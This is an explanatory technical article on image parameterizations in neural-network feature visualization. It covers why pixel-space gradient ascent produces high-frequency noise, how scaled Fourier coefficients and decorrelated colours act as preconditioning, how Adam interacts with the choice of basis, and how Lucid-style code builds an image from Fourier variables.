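# Fourier, decorrelated-colour and other image parameterizations in feature visualization

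## Optimizing an image for a network unit, and the noise that results

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. A person then looks at the image for clues to what that part detects. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and much of the later work follows the version in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). The result depends heavily on which numbers the program adjusts. Adjusting the red, green and blue values of every pixel, the obvious choice, tends to give an image full of fine noise. If the program instead adjusts the suitably scaled strengths of the waves that add up to the image, the picture is usually smoother and more legible for the same target.

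### Gradient ascent on an image

Each layer of a typical vision network outputs a three-dimensional block of numbers called activations. Two of the dimensions are positions in the image and the third is the channel. The network applies the same filter at every position of a channel, so a channel acts as a detector for one pattern across the whole image. A unit, or neuron, is a single number in the block, for one channel at one position. At the end, a classifier computes one number per class, called the class logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

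Any of these numbers, or a sum of them, can serve as the objective $f(x)$ for an image $x$. Training a network changes its weights to suit a set of images. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Backpropagation, the same procedure that training relies on, supplies the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$: for every pixel value, the rate at which $f$ would rise if that value rose slightly. The program then takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

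$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. A run can take thousands of steps (2,560 for most of the images that Olah and colleagues published).

The image depends on the objective. A channel objective fills the image with copies of the pattern, because every region contains units of that channel. For classes, Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by optimizing logits than by optimizing probabilities. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to suppress the evidence for all the others, though they also suggest that softmax may be hard to optimize through. The objective can also target something other than the network's built-in units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimizes images to match a concept vector, a direction in activation space that stands for something like "car" or "pool table". *SALVE* (2025) targets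 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once.

One could instead search a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most. These photographs, however, contain both the features that drive the activation and others that merely accompany them. An optimized image can separate the two, but only if a person can interpret it.

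When the variables being optimized are pixels, the activation rises as intended, but the image usually fills with speckle and fine repeating patterns. Olah and colleagues found that carefully tuning the step size did not fix this. Long runs brought out some of what a neuron detects, but the fine patterns still dominated. The researchers link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately computed changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Probing the Probes* makes the same comparison for concept vectors. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) also reports that such images lack any consistent global structure. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) treats high-frequency noise as the failure to guard against when visualizing features of diffusion models, a newer kind of network that generates images by removing noise in stages.

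The optimization meets its objective, since these noisy patterns do activate the unit strongly. But such patterns almost never appear in photographs, so they are little help in understanding what the unit responds to in ordinary use.

### How downsampling puts checkerboards into the gradient

Part of the noise comes from the way networks shrink images. A convolution slides a small window of weights across its input. A strided convolution moves the window more than one pixel at a time, which makes the output smaller than the input. On the backward pass, each output contributes to the gradient of every pixel in its window.

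On a one-dimensional input, windows three pixels wide with a stride of two cover pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6, and so on. Pixels 2 and 4 each lie in two windows, while pixels 1, 3 and 5 lie in only one. If all the weights and incoming gradients are equal, every other pixel receives twice the gradient of its neighbours. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others, in a checkerboard pattern. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) analysed this effect mainly in networks that generate images, where the same operation runs forwards, and noted that it also occurs in the backward pass of convolutional layers. Training could in principle find weights that even out the overlap, but it rarely did so completely in the generators they examined, and stacked layers often compounded the pattern at several scales.

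Max pooling, another common way to shrink the input, keeps only the largest value in each window. Its backward pass sends the whole gradient to the pixel that held the maximum, whereas average pooling spreads the gradient evenly across the window.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied saliency maps, which use the gradient of a classifier's output to mark the important pixels of a photograph. They followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, and measured how much of it was fine detail at each layer. The share jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 gave much the same curve, which suggests that the architecture causes the jumps, not anything the network learned. Replacing max pooling with average pooling substantially reduced the fine detail but did not eliminate it. In VGG16, an older network, pooling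 with a stride of one added less fine detail than pooling with a stride of two, while going from two to four made little further difference. Filtering the gradient helped less in a vision transformer, which has no max pooling.

The same group also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and tested how well the remainder predicted the change in the network's output when they perturbed the image. It did almost as well as the full gradient, and better than zeros, shuffled gradients or random noise. So much of the high-frequency content is nearly irrelevant to how the network responds to those perturbations. It still affects optimization, because gradient ascent follows the full gradient, including the high frequencies, for thousands of steps.

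These measurements cover single gradients computed at photographs, not the build-up over a whole optimization run. Olah and colleagues say that strided convolution and pooling are an important part of the cause, but that they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

### Images as sums of waves

"Fine" and "coarse" have an exact meaning in terms of the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For a greyscale image $I$ of width $W$ and height $H$, the transform computes one complex number for each pair of frequencies $(u,v)$:

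$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{W-1}\sum_{y=0}^{H-1} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(ux/W+vy/H)}$$

The wave completes $u$ full cycles across the image and $v$ down it. These numbers are its spatial frequencies.

A simple example is a 4×4 image in which 0 is mid-grey, 1 is lighter and −1 is darker. If every row reads 1, 0, −1, 0, the image contains one smooth cycle from left to right. The Fourier transform gives $F(1,0)=8$, an equal coefficient at $F(3,0)$, and zero everywhere else. (The coefficients of a real-valued image come in such mirrored pairs, and the second member adds no information.) If the pattern shifts one pixel to the right, every row reads 0, 1, 0, −1 and the coefficient becomes $F(1,0)=-8i$. Its magnitude, which measures how much of the wave the image contains, is still 8. Its phase, the angle in the complex plane that gives the position of the crests, has turned by 90 degrees.

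A checkerboard of 1 and −1 on the same grid has one non-zero coefficient, $F(2,2)=16$, at the highest frequency the grid can represent in both directions. The alternating pattern of a stride-two gradient appears at this frequency in the transform.

The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly, so sixteen pixel values and their Fourier coefficients hold the same information. Phase carries much of what people recognize, including edges, which appear where the crests of many waves line up. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) cites earlier vision research for the claim that human object recognition depends on phase, not magnitude.

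### Two regularities of natural images

Photographs of natural scenes have a characteristic spectrum. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs from England and Greece without buildings or roads. In each, amplitude (his term for magnitude) fell roughly as one over frequency, $1/f$, so power, its square, fell roughly as $1/f^2$. White noise, by contrast, has a flat spectrum by definition.

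Field argues that if a scene has about the same amount of contrast at every scale, whether viewed from near or far, then each octave (the band from any frequency to its double) must hold equal energy. The number of waves in an octave grows as $f^2$, so the power of each wave must fall as $1/f^2$. In white noise, all waves have the same average power, so the top octave holds about three quarters of the energy. In a photograph 256 pixels wide, which has roughly seven octaves, the top one would hold about a seventh.

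Field warned that his small sample of six pictures might be biased, and he named exceptions to the pattern, such as a field of grass or the night sky. The general pattern has held up in later measurements cited in *Nature in motion*, where amplitude falls as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ usually between 0.8 and 1.6 and about 1.2 on average. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* shows that man-made scenes can depart clearly from this pattern, as in a highly repetitive interior and a close-up of sound baffling.

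The other regularity is that red, green and blue tend to brighten together when light falls on part of a scene. For *Statistics of cone responses to natural images* (1998), Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao recorded 12 scenes near Baltimore and Brisbane at 43 wavelengths each, and computed how the eye's three types of cone would respond at every pixel. The three signals were strongly correlated. On a logarithmic scale, the directions along which the data varied independently were close to a brightness axis, a blue–yellow axis and a red–green axis, with standard deviations in the ratio 47 to 9.8 to 1. When they extended the analysis to 3×3-pixel patches, none of the patterns they found mixed brightness with colour, or one colour axis with the other.

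The exact ratio does not carry over to a camera's red, green and blue, because the scenes were mostly foliage and two of the cone types have heavily overlapping sensitivities, which reduces the red–green variation. But most of the variation in a photograph is still in brightness, and a pixel's red value rarely jumps while its green and blue stay the same. Pixel variables reflect neither regularity. A step of a given size is equally easy at every frequency and in every direction of colour, so using pixel variables does nothing to suppress coloured speckle.

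### Three responses to the noise

One way to reduce the noise is to penalize it. The program maximizes $f(x)-\lambda R(x)$, where $R$ grows with roughness and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* combines it with a penalty on large pixel values. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to penalizing each Fourier component according to its frequency. Both methods also weaken real edges, which contain high frequencies too. A bilateral filter, which smooths while preserving edges, reduces this damage a little.

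Another response is to make the image robust to transformations. Before each gradient computation, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small amount, so a pattern must activate the target in many positions. This tends to remove checkerboards that depend on exact pixel positions. Odena and colleagues showed this with DeepDream, a related method that amplifies whatever a layer already responds to. The artefacts were severe when the image stayed in a fixed position, and shifting it at every step reduced them. Olah and colleagues report that even small transformations help considerably, especially when high frequencies are also restrained.

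The remaining response is to change the variables. An image parameterization is a differentiable function $g$ that turns a set of variables $\theta$ into an image $x=g(\theta)$. The program computes the gradient with respect to the image as before, and the chain rule carries it back to the variables:

$$\nabla_\theta f(g(\theta)) = J_g(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the variables. In the pixel parameterization $g$ changes nothing and $\theta$ is just the image.

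Some methods keep the image in pixels and filter the gradient. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* takes the Fourier transform of the gradient at each step, divides each component by its frequency and transforms the result back. This resembles a penalty, but fine detail can still accumulate wherever the gradient consistently reinforces it. Olah and colleagues show that blurring the gradient in this way is equivalent to a change of variables.

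*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev et al., 2018) gives four reasons why rewriting the variables matters even when the objective stays the same.

1. The optimization can become easier. Numerical analysts have long used preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix before each step, and this is equivalent to ordinary gradient ascent in linearly changed variables.
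2. The optimizer can end up at a different solution. An objective of this kind usually has many local maxima, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the optimizer reaches it. New variables enlarge some basins and shrink others, which changes the likely result.
3. The parameterization can rule images out. Some functions $g$ produce only a subset of all possible images, and the optimizer can find solutions only within that subset. The constraint may be as simple as a black border or as subtle as requiring a small neural network to generate every colour from its coordinates.
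4. The variables can describe something other than a flat image. The program can optimize the texture of a 3D model, for instance, by backpropagating through the rendering process. Since one view shows only part of the object, it renders from a new random angle at each step.

A full set of Fourier coefficients can produce every image that pixels can, so only the first two reasons can explain why optimizing the coefficients gives a different picture from optimizing pixels.

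## How a change of variables changes each gradient step

The simplest image parameterization multiplies the variables $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $A$ to give the image $x=A\theta$. Scaled Fourier coefficients fit this form, except that a final function usually keeps the colours within range. The matrix alone determines how a gradient step differs from a step taken on pixel variables.

### The step in the image

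Let $g=\nabla_x f(x)$ be the pixel gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the variables is $A^{\top}g$, so plain gradient ascent changes the variables by $\eta A^{\top}g$. The image then changes by

$$\Delta x = A\,\Delta\theta = \eta\,AA^{\top}g$$

With pixel variables, the change would be $\eta g$. Changing the variables is therefore equivalent to multiplying the pixel gradient by $AA^{\top}$ before each step, which is preconditioning. Conversely, filtering the gradient with any symmetric positive-definite matrix $P$ is equivalent to plain ascent in some other set of variables, because $P$ equals $AA^{\top}$ for some $A$ (its matrix square root, for example). For a nonlinear parameterization, the Jacobian $J_g$ replaces $A$, and the formula holds for small steps.

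To first order, the new step changes the objective by $g^{\top}\Delta x=\eta\lVert A^{\top}g\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the ascent still goes uphill. If $A$ is invertible, $A^{\top}g$ is zero only where $g$ is zero, so $f$ keeps the same stationary points and its maxima remain maxima. The change of variables then affects the route and speed of the ascent, but not the set of images where it can stop. If $A$ is not invertible, it acts as a hard constraint.

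In an image of two grey pixels, the coarse component is the brightness the pixels share, and the fine component is the difference between them. Suppose the activation's gradient is $g=(1,-0.2)$, so that brightening the left pixel raises the activation and brightening the right one lowers it slightly. A step in pixel variables changes the image by $\eta\,(1,-0.2)$. If the variables are instead the strengths of the two components, with a scale of 1 for the coarse one and 0.1 for the fine one, the step becomes about $\eta\,(0.41,\,0.39)$. Both pixels brighten almost equally, even though brightening the right one lowers the activation slightly. The activation still rises, but only about a third as much for the same $\eta$.

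### Scaled and unscaled Fourier coefficients

For a full image, let $F$ be the Fourier transform, normalized so that it preserves lengths, and let $S$ be a diagonal matrix that holds a scale $s(f)$ for each spatial frequency $f$. The scaled Fourier parameterization is $x=F^{-1}S\theta$. If sines and cosines replace the complex exponentials, all the matrices are real and $AA^{\top}=F^{-1}S^2F$. In terms of frequencies, with hats for Fourier coefficients, the step is

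$$\widehat{\Delta x}(f)=\eta\,s(f)^2\,\hat g(f)$$

A variable's scale affects each gradient step twice. A variable with a small scale has little influence on the image, so its gradient is small. When the step changes the variable, the same scale shrinks the effect on the image again.

The simplest version of the scaling is $s(f)=1/f$. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest horizontal wave completes 112 cycles. For the same gradient, its step is 12,544 times smaller than that of a wave with one cycle.

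The choice of scale is based on the statistics of photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues recommend variables that are decorrelated and whitened, meaning that over natural images they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the covariance of $\theta$ is the identity matrix, the covariance of $x=A\theta$ is the preconditioner $AA^{\top}$. The preconditioner is then the covariance matrix of natural images, and $s(f)^2$ is their power spectrum, which Field found to fall roughly as $1/f^2$. Steps are therefore larger along directions in which photographs vary more.

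The Fourier basis is useful for decorrelating pixels because the correlation between a pixel and its neighbour is about the same everywhere in a photograph, which makes the coefficients of different waves nearly uncorrelated. The colour channels remain correlated, and decorrelating them requires a separate matrix.

Without the scaling, $S$ is the identity and so is $AA^{\top}$. Plain gradient ascent in orthonormal Fourier coefficients then produces the same sequence of images as ascent in pixels, apart from rounding errors, if both start from the same image. Random starts make no difference on average, because the Fourier transform turns Gaussian white noise into Gaussian white noise. A transform with another normalization multiplies every step by the same constant, which is equivalent to changing the step size.

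Optimizing "in the frequency domain" therefore cannot by itself remove noise under plain ascent. If a program gives smoother images after such a change, the cause must be something else, such as a scale in the inverse transform or a different optimizer, step size, penalty or starting image. A scaled parameterization also changes the starting image, because white noise in $\theta$ becomes an image whose spectrum follows $s(f)$. A comparison that draws random variables separately in each parameterization thus changes both the starting image and the gradient steps.

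### Adam and the choice of basis

Olah and colleagues made most of their published images with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each variable separately, at a learning rate of 0.05. For every variable $i$, Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and a running average $v_i$ of its square, and takes the step

$$\Delta\theta_i=\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient of a scaled Fourier coefficient is $s(f)\,\hat g(f)$. The factor $s(f)$ appears in both $m_i$ and $\sqrt{v_i}$, so it cancels as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. Every coefficient whose gradient keeps its sign moves by about $\eta$ per step, whatever its scale. Only the passage back into the image brings in the scale, and the image step is therefore proportional to $s(f)$, where plain ascent gives $s(f)^2$. In the 224-pixel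 example, the finest wave moves 112 times more slowly than the coarsest, not 12,544 times.

Under Adam, the scale largely determines the spectrum of each step. With $s(f)=1/f$, the step's amplitude falls off with frequency roughly as it does in a photograph. With no scaling, all waves change by similar amounts, so the step has a flat spectrum, like white noise. An unscaled Fourier basis therefore changes Adam's steps but does not reliably suppress fine detail.

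Random shifts of the image strengthen the effect of Adam. The checkerboard that a stride-two layer adds to the gradient stays fixed to the network's grid, so moving the image by one pixel reverses the checkerboard's sign relative to the image. Under random shifts, the gradient of the checkerboard component keeps changing sign, so $m_i$ averages towards zero while $v_i$ does not, and Adam takes a small step.

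The two-pixel example shows how much the optimizer matters. The table gives the change in the image divided by $\eta$, and the share of that change's energy (its squared size) in the fine component.

| Variables | Plain gradient ascent | First step of Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (1, −0.2), 69% fine | (1, −1), 100% fine |
| Unscaled components | (1, −0.2), 69% fine | (1.41, 0), 50% fine |
| Components with scales 1 and 0.1 | (0.41, 0.39), 0.02% fine | (0.78, 0.64), 1% fine |

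Plain ascent gives identical results in the first two rows. Adam gives a pure difference pattern in pixel variables but changes only the left pixel in unscaled components.

An orthonormal Fourier transform, written in sines and cosines, rotates the coordinate axes and may also reflect them. In research on training networks, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that rotating the axes rotates the path of stochastic gradient descent but does not otherwise change it. Adam lacks this property because it divides each coordinate by a separate running average.

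They then trained networks with Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. GPT-2, a language model, trained 16% more slowly and a small vision transformer 96% more slowly, while ResNet-50 was hardly affected. A rotation computed from the structure of the gradients made Adam faster on GPT-2, so changing the basis can also help. These experiments show that the basis affects Adam's performance, but they changed the coordinates of network weights, not of images, so they cannot show that the Fourier basis is a good one for feature visualization.

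### Steepest under which measure of distance?

Preconditioning also has a geometric interpretation. The gradient is often described as the direction of steepest ascent, which is the direction that gives the greatest gain for a step of a given length. That direction depends on how one measures length, and Olah and colleagues compare the directions given by three measures.

The $L_2$ length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the steepest direction under this measure is the gradient $g$. The $L_\infty$ length is the largest change to any single pixel. Changing the other pixels by the same amount doesn't increase this length, so the steepest direction is $\operatorname{sign}(g)$, which moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. In the decorrelated space, the length of a change is the $L_2$ length of $\delta$, the corresponding change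 in $\theta$. If $\Delta x=A\delta$, the gain is $g^{\top}A\delta$, which is largest for a given length of $\delta$ when $\delta$ points along $A^{\top}g$. The image then moves along $AA^{\top}g$, the preconditioned direction.

A small enough step along any of these directions raises the same objective, but the directions look very different as images. Olah and colleagues found that the decorrelated direction contained less high-frequency detail than the ordinary gradient and that the $L_\infty$ direction contained more. The increase comes from the sign function, which gives pixels with weak and strong gradients steps of the same size and so turns gentle variation around zero into a hard edge.

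Adam behaves much like steepest descent under $L_\infty$, and *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) draws on earlier work that treats it that way. Adam's first step is almost exactly the sign of the gradient, so on raw pixels it starts by adding the kind of detail that feature visualization tries to avoid. On scaled Fourier coefficients, it takes the sign of each coefficient's gradient, but the scaling already limits the amplitude of each wave. Over many steps, Adam's running averages soften this sign-like behaviour.

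### A coarse and a fine component on the way to their targets

A quadratic objective shows how the difference in speed plays out over a whole run. Let the image have one coarse and one fine component, and let the objective be highest when each component $x_k$ reaches its target $x_k^{*}$:

$$f(x)=-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k (x_k-x_k^{*})^2$$

The curvature $\lambda$ is the same for both. Starting from zero, plain gradient ascent with scale $s_k$ brings component $k$ to the following fraction of its target after $t$ steps:

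$$\frac{x_k}{x_k^{*}}=1-(1-\eta\lambda s_k^2)^t$$

Let $\eta\lambda=0.1$, with a scale of 1 for the coarse component and 0.1 for the fine one. Each step then reduces the coarse component's remaining distance by 10% and the fine component's by 0.1%.

The last column of the table below shows the result of keeping pixel variables and instead blurring the image after every step. The blur leaves the coarse component unchanged and halves the fine one.

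| Steps | Coarse component | Fine component, scale 0.1 | Fine component, image blurred at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 9.1% |
| 2,560 | 100% | 92% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.99% | 9.1% |

After 100 steps the two methods give almost the same image. With more steps, the fine component reaches its target under the scaled variables but never does in the blurred image. The blurred run settles where each step adds exactly as much fine detail as the blur removes. If the blur multiplies a component by $b$, this balance occurs where $\eta\,\partial f/\partial x=(1/b-1)\,x$. That is also the maximum of the objective minus a penalty of $\frac{1}{2\eta}(1/b-1)\,x^2$, so blurring the image moves the optimum. The penalty depends on the step size. If $\eta$ is half as large and the blur stays the same, the fine component settles at 4.8%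 of its target.

Blurring the gradient is equivalent to scaling the variables. A Gaussian blur multiplies each frequency of the gradient by a positive number, so it is a preconditioner. Two successive blurs of width $\sigma/\sqrt2$ equal one blur of width $\sigma$, so ascent with a gradient blurred by $\sigma$ is the same as plain ascent on a hidden image $\theta$ that the program blurs by $\sigma/\sqrt2$ to obtain $x$.

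Adam narrows the gap in speed between the components. Under plain ascent, where the step varies with $s^2$, a scale of 0.1 makes the fine component take about a hundred times as many steps as the coarse one to cover the same distance. Under Adam, the step varies with $s$, so the fine component takes about ten times as many.

The same quadratic explains why preconditioning is known to speed up optimization. Plain ascent overshoots by more at each step if $\eta\lambda s^2$ exceeds 2 for any component, so the component with the highest curvature limits the step size for all of them. Suppose the curvature is 1 for the coarse component and 100 for the fine one. In pixel variables $\eta$ must stay below 0.02, and at $\eta=0.01$ the coarse component reaches only 63% of its target in 100 steps. With a scale of 0.1 on the fine component, $\lambda s^2$ equals 1 for both, and both reach their targets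 in one step with $\eta=1$.

The scales that make optimization fastest therefore depend on the curvature of the objective, which differs between networks and between units. The covariance of natural images is computed from photographs, so it contains no information about the network. Olah and colleagues fairly describe it as a good first guess.

### From blurred gradients to preconditioning

People filtered gradients before anyone described the practice as a change of variables. The chronology in *Feature Visualization* credits Audun Øygard with introducing gradient blurring in 2015, in a post about visualizing the classes of the image classifier GoogLeNet. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski cite the same post for a Gaussian blur of the gradient that weakens during the run, so coarse structure forms before fine detail.

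Two posts from 2016 make this credit less certain. *Peeking inside Convnets*, on Øygard's own site, mentions blurring between iterations, which more naturally means blurring the image than the gradient. In *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, Mike Tyka thanks Øygard and Kyle McDonald as among the first to use filters such as Gaussian blurs "essentially as image regularizers". Blurring the image would have acted as a penalty and moved the optimum, whereas blurring the gradient would have acted as a preconditioner and left the optimum in place.

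Alexander Mordvintsev took another approach in a 2016 notebook that also circulates in a later copy, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (2018). Its Laplacian-pyramid normalization splits the gradient into frequency bands. The program blurs the gradient and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves the finest detail, then repeats this on the blurred version at half the resolution to get each coarser band. It then divides each band by its typical magnitude and adds the bands back together. According to the description of *deep-dream-tensorflow*, a repository based on Mordvintsev's work, the aim is to produce smooth and colourful images with little computation.

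The normalization gives each band, which covers roughly one octave, about the same energy. Field argued that photographs also have equal energy per octave, so Mordvintsev's procedure gives each step approximately the spectrum of a natural image, whatever the spectrum of the original gradient.

The divisors in this procedure change at every step, so it does not multiply the gradient by a fixed matrix as a Gaussian blur does. Olah and colleagues class it as an adaptive learning rate in the same space. This makes it similar to Adam, except that it has one divisor per band instead of one per variable.

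The 2017 article gave these techniques a single description. According to its statement of contributions, Mordvintsev had discovered that normalizing the gradient's frequencies had a radical effect on visualizations, and Olah recognized this as adaptive gradient descent in a different basis. The two then tried several ways to parameterize images. The work on preconditioning was probably the article's biggest technical contribution, according to the same statement. The new description also had a practical advantage, because a program that optimizes scaled Fourier coefficients can use any standard optimizer without special treatment of the gradient.

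Szokalski and Modrzejewski still filter the gradient. They visualize features of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 by optimizing its latent image, the compressed grid of numbers that a decoder turns into a picture, and they divide the gradient's spectrum by $f$. Under plain ascent, this would correspond to using variables with $s(f)=1/\sqrt f$, a milder scaling than $1/f$. But they use Adam, which rescales each latent value separately. If Adam receives the filtered gradient, the procedure no longer corresponds exactly to a fixed change of variables.

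The researchers compared runs with and without the filter and judged the images by eye. For six channels of the original layer, the filtered image looked better in four cases, equally good in one, and worse in one, where it was washed out. For six features from a sparse autoencoder, the filtered image was always at least as good. The sample is small, covers one layer of one model, and includes only features chosen for their promising starting images, but the results point in the same direction as earlier work on classifiers.

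### Faster progress or a different image?

Olah and colleagues leave open whether preconditioning only speeds up progress towards the same image that pixel ascent would eventually reach, or leads to a different image however long both runs continue. In favour of the first possibility, ordinary gradient ascent seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was moving slowly and had not converged. In favour of the second, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when they switched off all other regularizers. They add that a fair comparison is difficult because each method needs its own settings.

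A difference in speed is enough to reduce high-frequency patterns, so the reduction does not settle the question. In the quadratic example, the fine component has reached only 9.5% of its target after 100 steps, so the image looks smooth even though the optimum contains all of the fine detail. Stopping early acts as a regularizer here, and its strength depends on the number of steps. Practical runs also stop after a fixed number of steps, so this may account for much of the difference people see.

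The quadratic has a single maximum, however, so the choice of variables cannot affect the final image. It can when the objective ignores some aspect of the image. Suppose a unit responds only to the left of two pixels and is most active when that pixel equals 1. Starting from $(0,0)$, ascent in pixel variables ends at $(1,0)$. With scales of 1 and 0.1 for the coarse and fine components, every step raises the right pixel almost as much as the left, and ascent ends at $(1,\,0.98)$. Both images are exact maxima, so further steps change neither of them. In each case, plain ascent reaches the maximum nearest to the start, with distance measured in the variables being optimized.

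The right pixel in this example is not evidence about the unit, because the parameterization filled it in. Real units are unlikely to ignore any part of their input region completely, but Muzellec, Fel and colleagues found that removing the high frequencies from a classifier's gradient barely affected how well the gradient predicted the response to perturbations. Where the objective is that flat, the choice of variables can determine much of the image.

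Several separate maxima offer another route to a lasting difference. Let $c$ be the strength of a coarse pattern and $d$ that of a fine one, with the objective

$$f(c,d)=\tfrac12(c^2+d^2)-\tfrac14(c^4+d^4)-c^2d^2$$

Either pattern alone can drive the unit to its maximum, at $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, but each weakens the effect of the other. From $c=0.1$ and $d=0.2$, plain ascent with equal scales ends with the fine pattern because it started stronger. If the fine pattern has a scale of 0.1, the coarse one grows almost to full strength before the fine one changes noticeably. Further ascent then removes the fine pattern, and the run ends at $(1,0)$ and stays there however many more steps are taken. The smaller scale leaves the maxima in place but enlarges the coarse pattern's basin of attraction. From $c=0.1$, the run now ends with the fine pattern only if that pattern starts more than five times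 as strong as the coarse one.

Mordvintsev and colleagues describe this mechanism in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*. It is sound, but the examples above do not show how often it operates in a real vision network.

Adam is another source of lasting differences, because it depends on the basis even when the scales are equal. Singh tested this by having each optimizer reconstruct a 40×40 matrix of rank 3, written as the product of two factors, from so few measurements that infinitely many solutions fit them perfectly. Rotating both factors together leaves their product unchanged, so the objective is the same in every rotated basis. Gradient descent and a version of Adam with a single shared step size came fairly close to the original matrix, with relative errors below 0.3 at their best settings. Ordinary Adam also fitted the measurements, but its error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58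 at learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude.

Singh measured the distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's on four sets of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel. As the learning rate fell, this distance stopped shrinking at a level hundreds to thousands of times greater than the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports a related result for small neural networks, where rotating the data changed the type of solution Adam tended to reach and a suitable reparameterization removed this dependence on rotation. Neither work optimized an image for a network unit, but both are evidence that a change of basis under Adam can affect the solution as well as the speed.

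The diffusion-model work provides more direct evidence on the role of early stopping. Szokalski and Modrzejewski varied the learning rate and the number of steps for four features, apparently with the frequency filter on, since they had adopted it in the previous round of tuning. At a learning rate of 0.05, 100 steps gave clear images. Runs of 1,000 to 2,000 steps at 0.05 or 0.1 produced visible high-frequency artefacts. At 0.001, 100 to 200 steps were too few to converge. At 0.01, 1,000 steps gave coherent structure for one of the features.

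The total distance travelled seems to matter more than the number of steps. The product of learning rate and steps was 5 to 10 in the successful runs and at least 50 in those with artefacts. This fits the explanation that the filter delays fine detail and the researcher stops before it appears. It does not rule out a change of basin as well, and the results were again judged by eye.

A direct test would take a finished image from a scaled Fourier run and continue optimizing it in pixel variables, using the same objective and plain gradient ascent with small steps. If the image stays the same, it is a stable local maximum, and the Fourier variables led to a smooth solution. If speckle builds up while the activation climbs, the smoothness depended on stopping early.

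## Building an image from scaled Fourier coefficients

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert implemented their version of the method in Lucid, a TensorFlow library whose image function uses Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours by default. Lucent is a PyTorch version, first written by Lim Swee Kiat and developed further by Tom Lieberum. *Optimization Visualization* (GitHub user ryanholbrook, 2021) adapts Lucid's Fourier functions for a later version of TensorFlow, and the constants below come from that code. Lucent's documentation lists the same defaults for the decay power and the initial noise, and another PyTorch library, visual, computes the scale with the same formula.

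### From random numbers to pixels

The optimized variables are the real and imaginary parts of the Fourier coefficients. The program draws their initial values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Because the coefficients of a real-valued image come in mirrored pairs, the program stores only about half of them. For an image of even width $w$, it stores all $h$ vertical frequencies and $w/2+1$ horizontal ones. A 224×224 image therefore has 224×113 complex coefficients per colour channel, or 50,624 variables for 50,176 pixels.

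The 448 extra variables add no degrees of freedom to the image. Nearly all of them come from the first and last columns of the half-spectrum, which still contain both members of each mirrored pair. The rest are imaginary parts that have no effect on a real image. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.fft.irfft* gives the imaginary part of the zero-frequency coefficient as an example.

Next, the program computes the frequency of every coefficient in cycles per pixel, $f=\sqrt{f_x^2+f_y^2}$. Each of $f_x$ and $f_y$ runs from 0 to 1/2 in size, so $f$ reaches about 0.71 for the finest diagonal wave. The scale is

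$$s=\frac{\sqrt{wh}}{\max\left(f,\;1/\max(w,h)\right)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the decay power, 1 by default. The program multiplies each coefficient by its scale, applies the inverse transform and divides the result by 4. Two further functions then mix the colour channels and squash the values into the range from 0 to 1.

```
# h, w even;  alpha = 1;  sd = 0.01;  learning_rate = 0.05
re, im = normal(0, sd), normal(0, sd)   # each 3 × h × (w/2 + 1)
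f      = sqrt(fy² + fx²)                # cycles per pixel
scale  = sqrt(w·h) / max(f, 1/max(w,h))^alpha

repeat:
    z     = inverse_real_fft((re + i·im) · scale, size=(h, w)) / 4
    x     = sigmoid(mix_colours(z))
    score = objective(network(random_transform(x)))
    re, im = adam_ascent(re, im, gradient(score), learning_rate)
```

The floor of $1/\max(w,h)$ prevents a division by zero at the zero-frequency coefficient, which sets the average brightness. The floor equals the lowest non-zero frequency in the image, so it changes only that coefficient, giving it the same scale as the coarsest wave.

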